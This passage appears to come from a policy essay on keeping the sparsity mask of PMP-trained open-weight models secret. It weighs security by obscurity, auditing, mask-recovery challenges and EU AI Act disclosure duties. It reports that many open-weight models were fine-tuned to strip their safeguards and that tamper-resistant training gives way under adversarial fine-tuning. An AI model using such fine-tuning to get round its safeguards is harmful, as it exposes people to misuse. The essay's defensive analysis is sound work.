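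The amount of overlap between the gradients of trained and frozen weights at release doesn't determine how much work an outsider needs to do before fine-tuning succeeds, and neither does the number of possible masks. A developer who relies on these measurements to defend PMP could therefore be wrongly reassured.

### What developers say about secrecy

Developers usually give both commercial and safety reasons for withholding training information. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Wang and colleagues, university researchers, make the same two arguments on behalf of companies that release weights. They add that a developer could face legal or regulatory trouble if people associate it with a harmful version of its model.

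Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that protecting a competitive advantage or people's privacy can be a legitimate reason to withhold information, and ask only that developers be precise about what they are and aren't sharing. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, list two further reasons developers give for keeping parts of a system closed: they can't monitor models people have downloaded, and they have less control over access. Those are real drawbacks of releasing weights, but PMP doesn't remove them, because the developer still can't see who is fine-tuning the model or stop them.

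The misuse argument starts from a real problem, since Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. But this doesn't show that secrecy about training would have prevented the fine-tuning, and PMP's only published tests involved ordinary language tasks.

The competition argument is stronger for the mask than for the method. A developer who reveals the mask gives up whatever advantage it provides, but one who reveals only that it used PMP with a ratio of 0.7 gives up very little, since the paper is public. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, technology companies have long argued that openness about security would harm innovation, yet security practice became more open and the industry survived. That is a fair reply to the broadest version of the argument, but it is less convincing for training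 methods, which may have taken a company years and a lot of money to develop and could be copied by competitors at once.

### False assurance

The most serious objection to secrecy is that a developer may trust it too much. A company that believes keeping its mask secret will stop harmful fine-tuning might release a model it would otherwise keep closed. If the safeguard then fails, the risk of misuse is higher than it would have been without the safeguard.

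*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes how this happened with anonymised data. Organisations removed names from sensitive records, concluded that the records were safe and published them. In studies around the 2000s, researchers identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Specialists had expressed doubts well before then, but most organisations took the risk seriously only after someone had demonstrated an attack, when they could no longer withdraw the data they had published.

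PMP is at the earlier stage, with reasons for doubt but no published attack. The lack of an attack is weak evidence of security until capable people have tried to find one. Related defences give no reason for optimism. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, even models trained to resist tampering have withstood at most several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, although the inventors of such methods often claim thousands.

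Cryptographers try to find weaknesses in a scheme before anyone depends on it. The US standards agency NIST runs competitions in which entrants must publish a full description of their scheme, and researchers everywhere try to break it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* mentions that researchers recently broke the encryption scheme SIDH. The same attack worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Because each scheme's assumptions were clear, others could quickly discard ideas that relied on the same assumption as SIDH.

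A PMP developer could invite this kind of testing without revealing the mask of a commercial model. It could train a dozen small models with PMP, publish the weights and the full method, keep the masks secret, and offer a prize for recovering them. The company RSA offered similar prizes in 1991 for factoring the kind of large numbers its encryption relied on. The TinyLlama experiments ran on a single chip, so training the models would take little compute. If nobody recovered the masks, that wouldn't prove the commercial model's mask safe, but it would be much better evidence than the single plot of gradients published so far.

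One good argument for secrecy is that publishing a flaw helps in ordinary software because the developer can fix it, but nobody can fix weights that others have already downloaded. The security specialist Bruce Schneier has said that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Open-weight models are in this respect more like biology, where specialists are more cautious about publishing dangerous findings because the vulnerabilities are so hard to repair. Publishing an attack after a PMP release might therefore help people who would misuse it and leave the developer with no remedy.

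But if a flaw can't be fixed after release, it is more important to look for it beforehand, and testers need to know the method to do that. A licence that forbids people from searching for the mask would discourage academics and companies, who might have reported a weakness, but would have little effect on anyone already planning to break the law.

### Slower research

Secrecy about training also makes it harder to find out which safeguards work. According to Casper and colleagues, some studies found that filtering training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, while a test on gpt-oss found one version of filtering ineffective. Researchers would like to explain the difference, but developers' reports often omit how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

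Casper and colleagues also checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only one, the report on gpt-oss, described tests in which the developer tried to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have used safeguards without reporting them, but other researchers can't learn from successes or failures they don't know about.

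A secret mask could confuse outside researchers. Suppose a developer uses PMP without disclosing it, and a university group finds that the model responds badly to fine-tuning. The group might blame the architecture, the training text or its own settings, and spend months testing explanations that the developer could have ruled out in one sentence. Disclosing that a mask exists would prevent this without revealing any of its entries.

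### Ordinary users and auditors

PMP is meant to hinder all outside fine-tuning, so it affects harmless projects, such as adapting a model to a new language, as much as harmful ones. NTIA notes that hospitals and banks may want to run a model on their own computers to keep data confidential. To adapt a PMP model, they would have to ask the developer for the mask or accept worse results. In the TinyLlama experiments, a PMP model fine-tuned without the mask scored an average of nine points lower than an ordinary model.

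Large companies could probably negotiate access, but a student, a small charity or a researcher who wants to criticise the developer might not get it. This also matters for safety, because independent researchers use open-weight models to study how advanced systems behave. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a case where open weights made such work possible on a model close to the best available.

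Withholding the mask from auditors could lead them to underestimate a model's risk. Auditors estimate the worst a released model could do by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, which the UK AI Security Institute calls a crucial step before an open-weight release. Without the mask, they measure only what an outsider who also lacks it could achieve. Someone who later recovers the mask may get better results than the auditors did, as the authorised users in the PMP experiments did on most tasks. Auditors should therefore test the model both with and without the mask, and treat the more harmful result as the worst case.

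### Different information for different people

A developer doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. NTIA describes arrangements in which vetted researchers receive model weights that the public doesn't. With PMP, the weights would be public, and the vetted group would receive the mask. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | Public | Vetted auditors | Authorised partners |
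|---|---|---|---|
| That the developer used a mask, how it chose the mask, and the mask ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of fine-tuning and mask-recovery tests | Yes, except details that would help an attacker | Yes | Same as the public |
| The mask | No | Yes | Yes |
| The initial weights or seed | No | Only to check the mask | No |

The first row follows directly from Kerckhoffs's principle. If publishing that information would defeat the safeguard, keeping a key secret won't protect the model. The developer should also state what the mask isn't meant to prevent. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* recommends stating such limits explicitly for AI systems. For PMP, they would include attacks by outsiders who have an earlier checkpoint or a partner's fine-tuned model.

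Auditors need a way to check that they have received the real mask. At release, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the mask file, a 32-byte value that is easy to calculate from the file but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who had narrowed the mask down to a few candidates could hash each one and see which matches.

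The hash shows only that the developer hasn't changed the file since release. To check that the file matches the training run, an auditor can subtract the initial weights from the released ones and see whether the weights the file marks as frozen are the ones that didn't change. In principle, a developer could instead prove mathematically, without revealing the mask, that it trained the model in a certain way, but Casper and colleagues say that such proofs still take far too much computing power for large models.

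Each additional auditor is also another person who could leak the mask. The developer can limit this risk by letting auditors work with the mask only on the developer's computers, as long as the auditors can run whatever tests they choose.

### EU law

The EU AI Act regulates what providers of general-purpose models have to disclose, though it doesn't mention training masks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

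*Article 53*, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A sparsity mask isn't training content, so these rules don't appear to require providers to publish it.

Other information goes only to the authorities. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A developer who used PMP would presumably have to describe the method in it. It is less clear whether the authorities could insist on seeing the mask itself, but the EU AI Act also requires providers to cooperate with them "as necessary".

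Companies that build products on a model are entitled to information about it too, but the law, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer could probably rely on this protection to withhold the mask. It would have a harder time justifying not disclosing that the mask exists, because these companies need to know a model's limitations, and resistance to fine-tuning is one of them.

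The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from the duties to document the model for the authorities and to inform companies that build on it. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. A mask isn't on that list, so a PMP model could apparently qualify. Its developer might then have no routine duty under these provisions to tell anyone about the mask, including the AI Office.

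The licence could prevent this. Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning without the mask as "unauthorized", but a licence that allows everyone to modify the model authorises them to fine-tune it. A developer who also forbids outside fine-tuning by contract would lose the exemption. One who permits it and relies only on withholding the mask might keep the exemption, although a regulator could object that the permission has little practical value if the developer has deliberately made modification work badly. Neither the courts nor the Commission appears to have considered such a case.

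The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the law's category for the most capable ones. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists additional duties for providers of these models, including adversarial testing, measures against systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity. A developer of such a model would find it hard to argue that a secret mask reduced the risk without giving the authorities evidence that it worked.

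### Whether a PMP model is open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. They must also receive what they need to modify it, including the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the data. Özcan and colleagues observe that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code.

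A model with a secret mask almost certainly fails this test. The definition doesn't mention masks, but authorised partners need the mask to modify the model well, and it is withheld so that everyone else has to ask. Publishing the complete training code and settings could also reveal the mask, particularly if they included the seed.

The same model could therefore qualify as open source under the exemption in EU law but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition. "Open-weight" is the more accurate label, provided the developer also mentions the mask. Otherwise, people who download the model may reasonably assume they can adapt it as easily as any other.
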